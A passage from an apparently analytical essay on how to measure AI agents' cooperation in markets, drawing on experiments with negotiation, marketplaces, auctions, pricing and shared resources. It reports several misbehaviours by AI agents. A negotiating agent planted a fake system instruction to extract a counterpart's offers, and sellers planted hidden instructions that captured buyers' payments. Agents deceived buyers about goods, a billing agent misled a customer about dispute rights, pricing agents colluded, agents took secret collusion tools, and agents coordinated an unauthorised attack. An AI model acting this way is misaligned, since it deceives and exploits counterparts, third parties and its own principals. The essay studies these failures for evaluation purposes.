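One agent, "Inject+Voss", showed that scoring agents on value claimed can reward bad conduct. It sent its counterpart a message that looked like a system instruction, telling it to list its offers from opening to final and promising that "Inject+Voss" would not see the answer. The agent was among the best at claiming value but ranked in the bottom 12 percent for counterpart satisfaction.

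Using such outcomes as a criterion also requires a lot of data. Warmth and dominance together explained less than 1 percent of the variation between individual negotiations. Averaging over many negotiations removes much of the noise, and the researchers' simulations suggested that about 200 per agent were enough for stable rankings. Each finalist had 392 negotiations in each exercise. A hospital that negotiates 30 contracts a year would have a far less reliable criterion, and its agents would not all face the same suppliers.

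### Fast offers in a simulated marketplace

The agents in the competition could not choose their partners, but *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market where agents can. Customers' agents search for restaurants or building contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive proposals and pay for one. The researchers, mostly from Microsoft, ran versions with 33 customers and 99 businesses and with 100 customers and 300 businesses, all fictional.

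Their main outcome is consumer welfare, the sum over all completed purchases of:

customer's gain = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. The researchers set the value at twice the average price of the items requested. Suppose a customer wants a dish at a restaurant with live music, and the dish costs $11 on average, so the value is $22. If the agent pays $10, the customer gains $12 if the restaurant has live music and loses $10 if it doesn't. Both purchases would count equally in a tally of completed deals.

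Consumer welfare omits the businesses' gains, so it differs from joint surplus. An agent that negotiates a restaurant's price down from $12 to $10 raises consumer welfare by $2 and leaves joint surplus unchanged. Consumer welfare suits someone who cares only about the customers, but an agent can raise it either by finding a better match or by taking more of the seller's margin.

In the market with 300 businesses, raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced consumer welfare by 4.3 percent for GPT-4o, 44 percent for GPT-5 (running with minimal reasoning) and 65.4 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues describe this as performance degrading with scale, but the market stayed the same size in this experiment. Most of the models contacted only a few of the businesses they could see. The researchers suspect that the longer lists led agents to talk to more unsuitable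 businesses, whose poor offers then arrived early enough to win.

Agents chose the first proposal they received 60 to 100 percent of the time and rarely chose the third. The researchers reported a 10- to 30-fold advantage for responding first, but it was smaller in some cases. For example, when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, it chose the first proposal 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent, a ratio of 4.5. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully, but anyone using completion counts should check whether their agents still favor the first proposal.

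If buyers' agents usually accept the first offer they receive, the number of deals a selling agent completes depends partly on its speed. For example, one supplier's agent might reply at once with a standard offer, while another first checks the stock and works out a delivery date that suits the hospital. The quick agent will complete many more deals, even on worse terms. This would only add noise if response speed were unrelated to the cooperation score. But a cooperative agent may well be slower because it asks questions and checks that it can keep its promises, and then a valid cooperation score would look useless or even harmful when tested against completed deals. A marketplace operator could remove most of this distortion by holding all the proposals until a deadline and showing them in random order.

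Deception can distort the count in the same way. Bansal and colleagues let some businesses add fake credentials, invented reviews or text disguised as system instructions to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but GPT-4o and two smaller models often sent all their payments to the dishonest business when its description contained hidden instructions. In a market full of customers this easy to manipulate, dishonest sellers would have the best completion figures.

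### Trade counts and efficiency in a double auction

The efficiency ratio also applies to whole markets. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated a double auction experiment by the economist Vernon Smith (1962) with language models in place of people. In a double auction, the system stock exchanges use, buyers post bids and sellers post asking prices at the same time, and a trade takes place when one side accepts the other's price.

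Eleven buyers and 11 sellers could each trade one unit per round. On each side, reservation values ran from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of $0.25. Each agent knew only its own value and had instructions to maximize its profit. Economic theory predicts a price of $2.00 and six trades, between the six buyers with the highest values and the six sellers with the lowest. Those buyers' values total $15.75 and those sellers' values total $8.25, so the largest possible surplus is $7.50.

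More trades can produce less surplus, even when every trade benefits both sides. Adding the buyer who values the good at $1.75 and the seller whose cost is $2.25 makes seven trades possible, each with a gap of exactly $1.00 between the buyer's value and the seller's cost: the $1.75 buyer with the $0.75 seller, the $2.00 buyer with the $1.00 seller, and so on up to the $3.25 buyer with the $2.25 seller. The total surplus is $7.00 and the efficiency ratio is 0.93, because the market has produced a unit for $2.25 that nobody outside the original six buyers values at more than $1.75.

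Struski and colleagues ran five rounds with each model and repeated the experiment ten times. Efficiency ranged from 0.36 to 0.91, depending on the model and the round. The smallest model, GPT-5.4 mini, did best. In its fifth round it averaged 6.2 trades, slightly more than the predicted six, but captured only 0.91 of the available surplus, a shortfall that someone counting only trades would have missed.

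The larger GPT-5.4 mostly failed in the opposite way. Its agents kept improving their offers by one cent and rarely accepted the other side's price. In the fourth round they completed only 2.2 trades on average, with an efficiency of 0.36. In the third round they averaged 3.0 trades and an efficiency of 0.56. Three trades between the three buyers with the highest values and the three sellers with the lowest costs would have created $6.00, or 0.80 of the maximum, so part of the third-round loss probably came from the wrong agents trading.

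These failures do not show that the larger model was unwilling to cooperate, since the researchers had told every agent to pursue its own profit. The researchers also warn against treating high prices in such markets as proof of collusion, because the models often fail to reach the competitive price anyway. Their claim that human markets are more efficient has indirect support from prices, though they list no efficiency figure for Smith's human traders. In the fifth round, the typical deviation from $2.00 was 3.5 percent for the humans and 11.7 percent for GPT-5.4 mini, the best of the models.

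## Measuring exploitation of counterparts and disputes

Joint surplus doesn't measure how an agent got its gains, but the hospital's conceptual criterion rules out lying to suppliers, exploiting their obvious mistakes and breaking commitments. To test whether a cooperation score predicts such conduct, the hospital needs an outcome that measures how the agent treated its counterpart.

An agent can have few disputes because it is honest or because its victims don't find out, since a dispute starts only when the counterpart notices something and complains. Dispute counts are convenient because companies and card networks already collect them, but it is better to define exploitation first and then ask how much of it ends in a dispute.

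### Four forms of exploitation

One form of exploitation is taking a lopsided share of the joint surplus. When a case of syringes is worth $100 to the hospital and costs the supplier $60, a price of $62 gives the hospital $38 of the $40 surplus, or 95 percent. Outsiders rarely know both reservation values, but they can make a rougher comparison using prices. If the supplier sells the same case to similar hospitals for about $80, this hospital's agent is paying about $18 less than others do. That isn't proof of misconduct, since a supplier whose syringes are about to expire may be glad to get $62.

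How the agent got its share matters too. In an example from *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), two copies of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 bargain over a kilogram of rice. The seller can go as low as $1.29, and the buyer can get the rice elsewhere for $2.00. The seller offers it for $1.95 and calls this a "fair price". A sale would give the seller $0.66 of the $0.71 available and save the buyer $0.05. The buyer does not know the seller's limit, and the description looks misleading only to someone who does. Even then, an evaluator has to decide whether "fair" is a factual claim or ordinary sales talk.

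Deception about quality is harder to see in prices. In the market described in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), an honest seller earns $4 on a high-quality product and $1 on a low-quality one. A seller who passes off the low-quality product as high-quality earns $6, and the buyer loses $4. The joint surplus is $2, the same as in an honest sale of the low-quality product. The price also matches what honest sellers charge for the high-quality product, so detecting the deception requires a record of the product's real quality.

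The other two forms are broken commitments and deals beyond the counterpart's limits, such as when a supplier's agent agrees to sell goods for $105 that cost the supplier $110. The price is enough to identify such a deal only in extreme cases, such as the $4,000 quote for a $40,000 order.

| Form of exploitation | Records an evaluator needs | What prices alone can show |
|---|---|---|
| Lopsided share of the surplus | Both reservation values | How the terms compare with other buyers' or sellers' terms |
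| Deception about quality | The true quality and what the agent said about it | Usually nothing |
| Broken commitment | What the agent promised and what it did | Nothing |
| Deal beyond the counterpart's limit | The counterpart's reservation value | Only extreme cases |

### Safety failures in BazaarBench

Researchers can keep all of these records in a simulated market, because they decide who owns what. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a marketplace like Craigslist or Facebook Marketplace, in which strangers list second-hand goods, haggle and rate one another. Each market had 100 agents that both bought and sold. Each agent started with three to eight items from a public sample of eBay listings.

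The researchers ran three markets for 30 simulated days, each with a different language model controlling all 100 agents. They then copied each market as it stood on day 30. In every copy, the model under test took over the same 20 agents, keeping their goods and histories, while the original model still controlled the other 80. Each copy ran for seven more days. Testing five models with three sets of instructions in each of the three markets took 45 runs.

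The ordinary instructions told agents to pursue their principal's interests without lying and to list only items they owned. A second version added deadlines, including one to make three sales within five days. The third, which Wang and colleagues call adversarial, kept the ordinary text but also told agents to get money from others by means such as listing goods they did not own and overstating the goods' condition.

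The researchers looked for six types of failure:

| Failure | Example | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated condition | Listing a phone as "like new" when it entered the market as "good" | Inventory records |
| Item not owned | Listing a phone that the seller does not have | Inventory records |
| Conflicting promises | Promising one phone to two buyers | Inventory and deal records |
| Early confirmation | Asking a buyer to confirm a purchase before the delivery date | A language model's judgement |
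| Personal information | Sharing a phone number or asking for payment outside the platform | A language model's judgement, and records for photos |
| Unsupported reputation | Claiming 200 five-star reviews when the profile shows none | A language model's judgement |

Not all six types are exploitation. For example, an agent that sends a photo showing its principal's house number has failed its own side. Adding up all six would therefore mix unfairness to counterparts with carelessness towards the principal.

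Wang and colleagues also recorded how far each failure got. Suppose a seller's phone is in "good" condition. The failure is *considered* when the seller contemplates, in its recorded reasoning, listing the phone as "like new", and *attempted* when the seller tries to post that listing. It has *reached another participant* once the platform stores the listing, and has been *acted upon* once a buyer makes an offer. It is *carried through* if the sale completes after an inspection or on the delivery date. The count depends heavily on the stage chosen. With adversarial instructions, GPT-5.4 attempted 677 overstated listings, of which 107 were carried through.

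The main measure is the share of the tested sellers' committed deals that the platform recorded as completed even though the item was unavailable or its condition was overstated. A deal is committed once the buyer and seller have agreed on an offer or scheduled an exchange. This share rose from 15.4 percent (141 of 916 deals) with ordinary instructions to 33.4 percent (370 of 1,109) with adversarial ones. Average weekly earnings per tested agent rose from about $20 to about $33.

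| Tested model | Ordinary instructions | Adversarial instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.1 percent | 16.2 percent |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9 percent | 55.5 percent |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2 percent | 16.3 percent |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5 percent | 31.1 percent |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7 percent | 41.4 percent |

GPT-5.4 had the second-lowest share with ordinary instructions and by far the highest with adversarial ones. Anyone predicting how agents will treat counterparts therefore has to specify what the principals will ask for. The two columns measure different things because the second depends heavily on whether a model obeys a dishonest principal.

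The platform's own completion rate fell only slightly, from 86 to 83 percent of committed deals involving a tested agent. In this market, "completed" meant that both sides had pressed a button to confirm the deal. A buyer could do that without receiving the item, so a deal recorded as completed may be a breach.

Buyers had little chance of noticing, because the tool they could use to inspect an item at a meeting nearly always returned a value that matched the seller's claim. The platform also stored inventory warnings that it never showed to buyers, and 843 of the 881 deals with such a warning went through. In 38 deals under adversarial instructions, the inspection showed a worse condition than the seller had stated. Buyers cancelled 31 of those deals and completed six.

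Wang and colleagues therefore recalculated the results as if every inspection had revealed the truth and every buyer had then refused the item. Average weekly earnings were $17.65 with ordinary instructions and $18.18 with adversarial ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On these assumptions, cheating increased earnings only when buyers couldn't detect it.

The original rise in earnings is somewhat fragile. Most of it came from selling goods that the sellers never had. The rise is also no longer distinguishable from zero without a rule for sales in which the item's recorded cost was more than ten times its price.

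The reasons for the bad deals also differed between instructions. Of the 141 bad deals under ordinary instructions, 126 involved an item that the seller had already sold to someone else, and only two involved an overstated condition alone. In one case, a GPT-5.4-mini seller relisted a wall charger it had already sold and agreed to sell it to three more buyers. Its recorded note mentions a queue of offers to clear but not that the charger was gone. The seller could see its earlier deals, but the platform did not mark individual items as sold, so this looks more like poor bookkeeping than greed. The hospital would still count these cases because the buyers were just as badly off, but a researcher interested only in willingness would leave them out.

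A score can count exploited deals or measure their share of all deals, and deadlines can affect the two differently. The tested agents attempted 107 conflicting promises with deadlines and 71 without, but they also made many more deals with deadlines. The share of sellers' committed deals with an unavailable or overstated item was slightly lower with deadlines, at 13.8 percent compared with 15.4 percent. The count is more useful to a regulator concerned about the number of victims, while the share is more useful for comparing agents' conduct in a typical deal.

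These figures do not estimate fraud on real platforms. Each combination of market, model and instructions ran only once, and the simulation did not include returns, refunds or disputes. The headline shares are fairly reliable within the simulation because they come from inventory records. A language model judged some of the failures, and people who checked 200 of its judgements agreed with 94 percent.

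### When the buyer cannot judge quality

A buyer who receives an empty box will eventually notice, but a car owner who pays for a new gearbox may never learn whether the old one needed replacing. Economists call such services credence goods because, even after the sale, the buyer has to take the seller's word for what was needed.

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated this kind of market with GPT-5.1 as both buyers and sellers. In each market, four sellers compete for four buyers. Each buyer has either a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and only the sellers can tell which. A full treatment costs the seller $6 and solves either problem. A cheap treatment costs $2 and solves only the small one. A buyer whose problem is solved gains $10 before paying the seller, and one who stays out of the market gets $1.60.

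The seller can cheat by under-treating (giving a big problem the cheap treatment), over-treating (giving a small problem the full one) or overcharging (billing the cheap treatment as the full one). The researchers could count each kind of cheating because they had assigned the problems themselves. Overcharging only moves money from buyer to seller, but under-treating also destroys value. If every seller treats honestly, the four buyers' deals create $24 in total on average. If every seller always uses the cheap treatment, treating a small problem creates $8 and treating a big one loses $2, so the average total falls to $12.

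In single-round markets, sellers with no stated objective always intended to use the cheap treatment and charge the high price, and buyers stayed out of the market. Over 16 rounds, sellers cut their prices and most buyers entered, but sellers kept cheating. Under-treatment was nearly universal among sellers told to maximize their own payoff. When buyers could recognize these sellers from one round to the next, they kept returning, even though the four buyers together earned $55 over the 16 rounds, about half of the $102 they would have made by staying out. Repeat business would therefore have been misleading evidence that these sellers treated buyers fairly.

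In the repeated markets, sellers told to maximize their payoff charged roughly $4 to $6 for the full treatment, which cost them $6 to provide. A seller charging $5 would lose $1 on every big problem it treated properly. Anyone who knew the sellers' costs could have worked this out from the prices, but the buying agents seem to have looked mainly at whether the price was low.

Sellers did not reliably behave better when buyers could recognize them. Among sellers with no stated objective, under-treatment fell from 99.8 to 86.7 percent with recognition, but the evidence on their overcharging conflicts. Overcharging was slightly lower with recognition in a regression on sellers' intentions, whereas the comparison with human markets lists it at 62 percent without recognition and 100 percent with it.

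Rules had a clearer effect. When sellers were liable, meaning they had to solve the buyer's problem, all buyers took part and under-treatment was impossible. Sellers overcharged instead if they were told to maximize their payoff or given no objective. If a marketplace introduced such a rule, its count of under-treated buyers would drop to zero even if the agents had not improved.

The sellers' instructions mattered most. In the unregulated market without recognizable sellers, a line telling sellers to care only about fairness brought under-treatment down to 1.7 percent. Human sellers in an earlier experiment with almost the same design under-treated 73 percent of the time. Rates so close to 0 or 100 percent make poor criteria. If every agent in a comparison cheats almost always, or almost never, the agents differ too little for even an excellent cooperation score to show much relationship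 with the exploitation rate. Erlei and Meub used only one model, so we can't tell from their study how much models would differ under the same instructions.

### Disputes that nobody files

Outside a simulation, evaluators rarely have these records, so they may turn to disputes. The best-known kind is the chargeback, in which a cardholder complains to the bank that issued the card and the bank takes the payment back from the merchant. The number of disputes depends on several things besides the agent's conduct:

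disputes = exploited deals × share noticed × share of those reported + complaints without exploitation

Suppose two selling agents each complete 10,000 deals, every buyer who notices exploitation files a dispute, and nobody files an unfounded one.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Deals | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Exploited deals | 200 | 50 |
| Share noticed | 10 percent | 80 percent |
| Disputes | 20 | 40 |
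| Dispute rate | 0.2 percent | 0.4 percent |
| Exploitation rate | 2 percent | 0.5 percent |

If Agent A exploits four times as many buyers as Agent B but has half the disputes, the dispute rate ranks the two agents in the wrong order. The ranking is wrong whenever A's victims notice less than a quarter as often as B's, and more data would not correct it.

The share of faults that buyers notice can easily differ this much between agents. Agent A might recommend unnecessary services, as a dishonest mechanic does, which buyers can easily miss, while B sends goods late, which they can easily see. This share may also be related to the cooperation score. An agent that scores well because it is open with others may give buyers itemized bills and delivery records, which make its occasional faults easy to spot. Higher scores could then correlate with more disputes even if the score is valid.

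Auditing a random sample of deals avoids this problem if the auditor can find out what happened. Among 1,000 randomly chosen deals from each agent, an auditor would expect to find about 20 exploited buyers for Agent A and five for Agent B. The standard error of the difference is about five, so the sample would nearly always put the agents in the right order. An audit also shows what share of the exploitation leads to a dispute, so the evaluator can judge how far to trust the dispute rate elsewhere. A hospital with 30 contracts a year could audit all of them, but at Agent A's rate it would find an exploited supplier less than once a year.

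### How payment rules change the count

Even when a buyer notices, the payment method affects whether there is a dispute to count. A legal briefing published by Mondaq explains the US rules. Regulation Z, which covers consumer credit cards, lets buyers dispute charges for goods they did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. Regulation E deals with unauthorized electronic transfers from consumer accounts. If a consumer gives an agent payment credentials, the law presumes that the agent's payments are authorized, even when they go beyond what the consumer intended. State law governs commercial payment orders, which generally bind the customer if the bank followed the agreed security procedure in good faith.

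The same bad purchase could therefore lead to a dispute if paid by credit card but not if paid by bank transfer. If the hospital pays its suppliers by transfer, it may have no chargebacks. Chargebacks also don't record a purchasing agent's mistreatment of suppliers, because buyers file them against sellers. A supplier that the hospital's agent has misled can complain, sue or stop dealing with the hospital, but none of this appears in card records. A purchasing agent that files many disputes may itself be exploiting sellers.

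Some newer payment systems have no built-in way to dispute a payment. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) describes x402, a standard that lets an agent request something online, receive a price and pay in a single exchange using stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold a steady value. The standard's backers report hundreds of millions of payments. Refunds need an additional layer, so the absence of chargebacks on the basic system is not evidence of fair dealing.

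Some disputes do not involve exploitation. The Mondaq briefing warns that buyers who dislike what their agent chose have an incentive to claim that the goods were not as agreed. It also describes an agent that books a connecting flight matching every instruction but leaves the traveller one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The traveller might dispute the payment although the airline did nothing wrong. Counting that dispute against the airline's selling agent would blame it for the buying agent's poor judgement.

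Buyer fraud also adds unfounded claims. *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (2026) reports that platforms use software to make the first offer on a refund claim, and a human worker steps in if the customer rejects it. Decisions depend on the amount, the consistency of the evidence and the customer's privilege tier. One merchant described contesting claims mainly from customers whom the platform was unlikely to support. If an evaluator counts only successful claims, an agent that sells to high-tier customers may look worse than one that behaves the same way but sells to lower-tier customers.

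Sellers can also influence the dispute count. Merchants with high chargeback rates risk penalties or the loss of their payment processor, so they have a reason to settle complaints before customers go to their banks. A dishonest seller could instead mislead customers about their options. In a test conversation from *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a customer who has received a refund asks a billing agent running on the language model Kimi-K2.5 to open a formal dispute. The agent replies that the refund has closed the charge and that the system would automatically reject a dispute, although nothing in the policy supports either claim. This customer was owed nothing, but the same reply would also deter customers with genuine grievances, so an agent could have a low dispute rate because it deceives customers.

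### Agent-initiated payments in 2026

Little real-world data exists so far on disputes over purchases made by AI agents. Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up* reports that such purchases are still a small part of consumer card payments, although payment executives expect them to grow. JPMorgan Chase has been blocking agents that use its customers' card details, while other large banks allow some agent purchases. Dispute rates at these banks would reflect their policies as well as the agents' behaviour.

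The rules are also unsettled. The Paypers' *Pine Labs launches agentic commerce research* summarizes a comparison of payment rules in India and five Southeast Asian markets as of September 2026. None of the six markets has rules that clearly cover an agent that uses valid credentials to buy something outside its instructions. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) describes American Express's plan to protect cardholders from charges caused by agents' errors. Customers would have to try returning the goods first, and the company says claims may fail if the instruction was subjective, such as a request for the "best" product. An agent with vague instructions could therefore make many poor purchases without any successful claims. A related system for recording customers' instructions had no live integrations in October 2026.

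Missing evidence makes it hard to say who was at fault in a dispute. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026), a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark that tests merchants' websites, describes an agent that could not tell from a resort's page whether a stay fitted the budget. If the agent had booked and the bill had exceeded the budget, the agent would have had the only record of the terms displayed. A second legal article on Mondaq notes that a legitimate agent that misread its instructions, an agent under a criminal's control and an impostor can be hard to tell apart early in a dispute. A raw count of disputes does not separate these three cases.

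Companies that sell fraud and dispute services have published many warnings about agent payments, but these don't measure how often disputes occur. The Paypers reports one from Chargebacks911, which argues that the industry is introducing agent payments without adequate ways to resolve disputes over them. The argument may be right, but the company sells dispute-management software and cites no dispute rate for agent purchases, although it processes more than 2.4 billion transactions a year. ABC Money cites a survey by the payments firm NMI in which 58 percent of respondents worried that an agent might buy the wrong item, but that figure doesn't measure how often agents do so. A usable measure would include the number of agent-initiated payments and the number of disputes among them, broken down by payment method and reason for the complaint. It would also need an audit of payments that nobody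 disputed.

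## Measuring harm to third parties

Joint surplus, exploitation and disputes all concern the parties to a deal. The hospital's conceptual criterion also rules out shifting costs onto patients, other hospitals or anyone else outside the deal. Two agents can cooperate very well with each other while doing this, and an evaluator who measures outcomes only for the pair will count it as a success.

Suppose two suppliers sell the same syringes, which cost either of them $60 a case to provide. The hospital urgently needs two cases and would like two more as spare stock, which it values at $65 each. If the suppliers compete, the price falls to $60 and the hospital buys four cases. If their agents settle on $70 instead, the hospital buys only two:

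suppliers' gain = 2 × (70 − 60) = 20

hospital's loss = 2 × (70 − 60) + 2 × (65 − 60) = 30

net result = 20 − 30 = −10

The suppliers receive $20 of the hospital's $30 loss. Nobody receives the other $10, which the hospital loses by going without two cases it values at more than they cost.

Two suppliers' agents that collude to charge a hospital $70 instead of $60 are cooperating successfully with each other. This is a prisoner's dilemma, since both earn more at $70 than at $60 but each could earn still more by undercutting the other. The agent that undercuts is the defector, even though it saves the hospital money. If every pair of agents with high cooperation scores colluded and every pair with low scores competed, the score would have a correlation of 1 with the suppliers' joint gain and −1 with the total gain including the hospital's.

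The hospital buys from both suppliers, but it is a third party to their agreement. It could also be a party to a similar agreement. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that agrees with other buyers' agents on the most they will pay suppliers. If the hospital's agent did this, the hospital's records would show excellent prices.

### Prices above the competitive level

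In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two language-model agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods. The agents could not exchange messages, and their instructions were to maximize long-run profit, with no mention of collusion.

Because the researchers wrote the demand formula, they could calculate two reference prices. With a cost of 1.00 per unit, the competitive price was 1.47, at which neither firm could raise its current profit by changing its price alone. A monopolist owning both firms would charge 1.92. The price index, a common measure of collusion, places the observed price between the two:

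price index = (observed price − competitive price) ÷ (monopoly price − competitive price)

In the first experiment, which used GPT-4, prices were above the competitive level with both versions of the instructions. Agents whose instructions mentioned that a lower price usually sells more charged 1.69 on average, an index of about 0.5. Agents whose instructions only repeated the importance of profit charged much more, sometimes above the monopoly price. In February 2026 the researchers ran the second version again with GPT-5.2. Over 21 runs, the average price was 1.79, an index of 0.71, and the median was 1.72, an index of 0.56.

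The index doesn't measure what buyers lose, but the demand formula allows an estimate. When both firms charge the same price, the standard formula for buyers' total gain in this kind of market is:

buyers' gain per period = 25 × ln(1 + 2*e*^((2 − price) ÷ 0.25))

Buyers' surplus is about 72 at the competitive price and 33 at the monopoly price, so under full collusion buyers would lose about 39 per period, while the two firms together would gain about 23. The hospital example has the same pattern.

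A third party can lose even when there is no net loss. Fish and colleagues also had two agents bid repeatedly for an item that was worth the same to both, with the higher bidder paying its own bid. Agents whose instructions pointed out that low bids raise profits earned an average of 11.5 percent of the item's value each, compared with 0.6 percent for agents told that high bids win more often. Since one of the two always won, the auctioneer received the rest, about 77 percent of the value in the first case and 99 percent in the second. The bidders gained exactly what the auctioneer lost, so an evaluator who recorded only the total for everyone involved would see no change. The third party's loss therefore needs to be recorded separately.

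### How much depends on the other sellers

Most of these experiments pair an agent with a copy of itself. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the competitors in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using agents based on DeepSeek-R1. They told "patient" agents to maximize profit over a long horizon and "impatient" agents to maximize it over a short one.

| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
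|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22 percent |
| Two patient agents running on models of different sizes | 21 percent |
| One patient and one impatient agent | 10 percent |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7 percent |
| Three patient agents | 36 percent |
| Four patient agents | 11 percent |
| Five patient agents | 3 percent |

Patient agents are associated with overcharges ranging from 3 to 36 percent. Evaluators who compare agents on this outcome need to put them in the same market. A test with identical copies of an agent will probably overstate the harm it would do in a market with many different sellers.

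How a firm connects the model to its prices also matters. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied markets in which all buyers go to the cheapest seller. Agents that saw the full price history and set a new price every period kept prices high when they played copies of themselves. Agents that saw only summaries, and set probabilities for a range of prices every 25 or 50 periods, moved towards the competitive price. A cooperation score for the underlying model could not have predicted both results.

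### High prices without collusion

As in the double auction, high prices do not prove collusion. Cartel members keep prices high because they expect the others to punish a price cut. Tran and Yu (2026) tested for this threat in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* They copied a simulated market mid-run, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price for one period, and compared its rival's next price with the rival's price in the original run. If both firms charge 1.81 and the forced cut is to 1.63, a rival that also goes to 1.63 has matched the cut in full. Even a rival maximizing only its current profit would match roughly 30 to 40 percent of the cut, so a punishing rival has to match more than that.

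One small untrained model, Qwen3-0.6B, had a price index of 13. It charged far more than a monopolist would, earned 13% of the competitive profit and did not respond to its rival. Buyers paid this price because the agents misread the market, not because they were cooperating. After training against different opponents, two versions of this model earned nearly the full cartel profit when paired with themselves. One version did not react to a forced price cut. The other matched the cut completely, but its response was strong enough to make cutting unprofitable in only four of nine training runs. Of nine agents that set prices from instructions alone, one punished price cuts.

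Keppo and colleagues argue that this distinction matters little for consumers, who suffer from high prices whatever produces them. They are right about the harm, but someone checking a cooperation score also needs to know whether the harm comes from cooperation. A score might be strongly related to overcharging among agents that enforce cartels but unrelated to it among agents that mostly misread the market. The remedies also differ, since better market information might correct the misreading but help the cartels. An evaluator with access to a simulation should therefore record both the buyers' loss and how agents respond to a forced price cut. With real sales data, usually only the buyers' loss can be measured.

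### Shared resources

Agents can also harm outsiders by using up something that many people depend on. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which five agents fish the same lake for 12 months. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, see what everyone took and discuss it, and then the remaining fish double, up to the limit. If the agents take 50 tons from a full lake, the other 50 become 100 again and the agents can continue indefinitely. If they take 80, only 40 tons are left for the next month. The stock collapses if it falls below 5 tons. Versions with a pasture and a polluted river use the same arithmetic.

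The researchers measured the survival rate, the share of runs in which the resource lasted all 12 months, and efficiency, the total catch as a share of the 600 tons that the lake could have yielded. GPT-4o did best of the 15 models, with a survival rate of 53.3 percent and an efficiency of 55 percent. Several others emptied the lake in the first month and had an efficiency of 16.7 percent. When the researchers added a newcomer told to care only about its own profit, GPT-4o's survival rate dropped to 33.3 percent.

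These models date from 2024 or earlier, but newer ones fail at similar tasks. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of the same model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3) share an energy reserve that refills at a limited rate. Each agent was told to keep its own electricity running and could not communicate with the others. All three models preserved the reserve when the group's demand did not exceed its maximum refill rate, so a test without scarcity would have shown no problem. When demand was 1.2 times that rate, all three overdrew the reserve, and within five to seven rounds it had fallen below the level at which it refills fastest.

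The researchers also calculated what a planner acting for the whole group would have done, and what purely self-interested users would have. Both would have preserved the reserve if they gave reasonable weight to the future, so scarcity alone did not make the depletion unavoidable.

In both simulations, though, the agents that deplete the resource are also the victims, so depletion is a failure of cooperation within the group and shows up in the group's own outcomes. Depletion harms a third party if someone else needs the resource, such as a town that draws on the same reserve. A group can then cooperate well and still harm outsiders. In GovSim, the most efficient group takes 50 tons of fish every month and leaves 50. If the lake's birds need at least 70 tons at all times, that group harms them every month. The outcomes to record are the level of the resource compared with what outsiders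 need and the length of any shortfall.

The reservoir's level reflects what the whole group did. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that agents that don't respect a shared resource quickly extract more than one that does. A restrained agent in a greedy group would have the same depleted reservoir on its record as its neighbours.

### Bystanders and unauthorised actions

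Economists use the term negative externality for a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) gives the example of pollution from making aluminium, which the producer and the buyer have no reason to take into account. When a hospital's agent buys up syringes in a shortage, as in the earlier example, the outcome to record is how many operations other hospitals postpone as a result. There is much less experimental work on costs like these than on prices.

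*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists people whom an agent's order can affect without their consent, including a rival seller, the manufacturer and workers who rely on the product for their safety. Not all of their losses are harms that the agent should have avoided. Losing an order to a supplier with a better offer is ordinary competition, and counting the rival's lost revenue would penalize agents for finding good deals. An injury to a worker cannot be excused as ordinary competition. The evaluator has to decide which kinds of loss count before looking at the results.

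Harms are also hard to trace. The same work describes how a seller's web page, the search that found it, the model that followed it and the firm that let the agent place orders can all contribute to one bad purchase. An evaluator needs a log connecting each decision to the action it led to.

Agents can also work together on actions that none of them was authorised to take. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents in a test coordinated an attack on an outside company. Agents can do very well on measures of teamwork in a case like this, such as how well they share information and divide up tasks. A better outcome is the number of outside systems or accounts that the agents used without permission, together with the cost to their owners. Unauthorised use is easier to establish than an overcharge because the evaluator can check each action against a list of permissions.

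The agents' own descriptions of their conduct are a weaker guide. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether 12 models would accept tools for secretly colluding against other players. Some acknowledged that the tools were unfair and took them anyway, and an agent that refuses a tool described as unfair may accept the same tool without that description. Messages between agents are also a limited guide. *Colosseum* (2026) uses a language model to rate them for collusion from 0 to 5, and asks whether that is enough or whether evaluators must also measure actions. For pricing agents, evaluators must measure actions, since those of Fish and colleagues exchanged no messages at all. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso in which platforms and sellers harm consumers without any agreement, because each separately learns to exploit the biases of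 shopping agents.

### What would have happened without the agents

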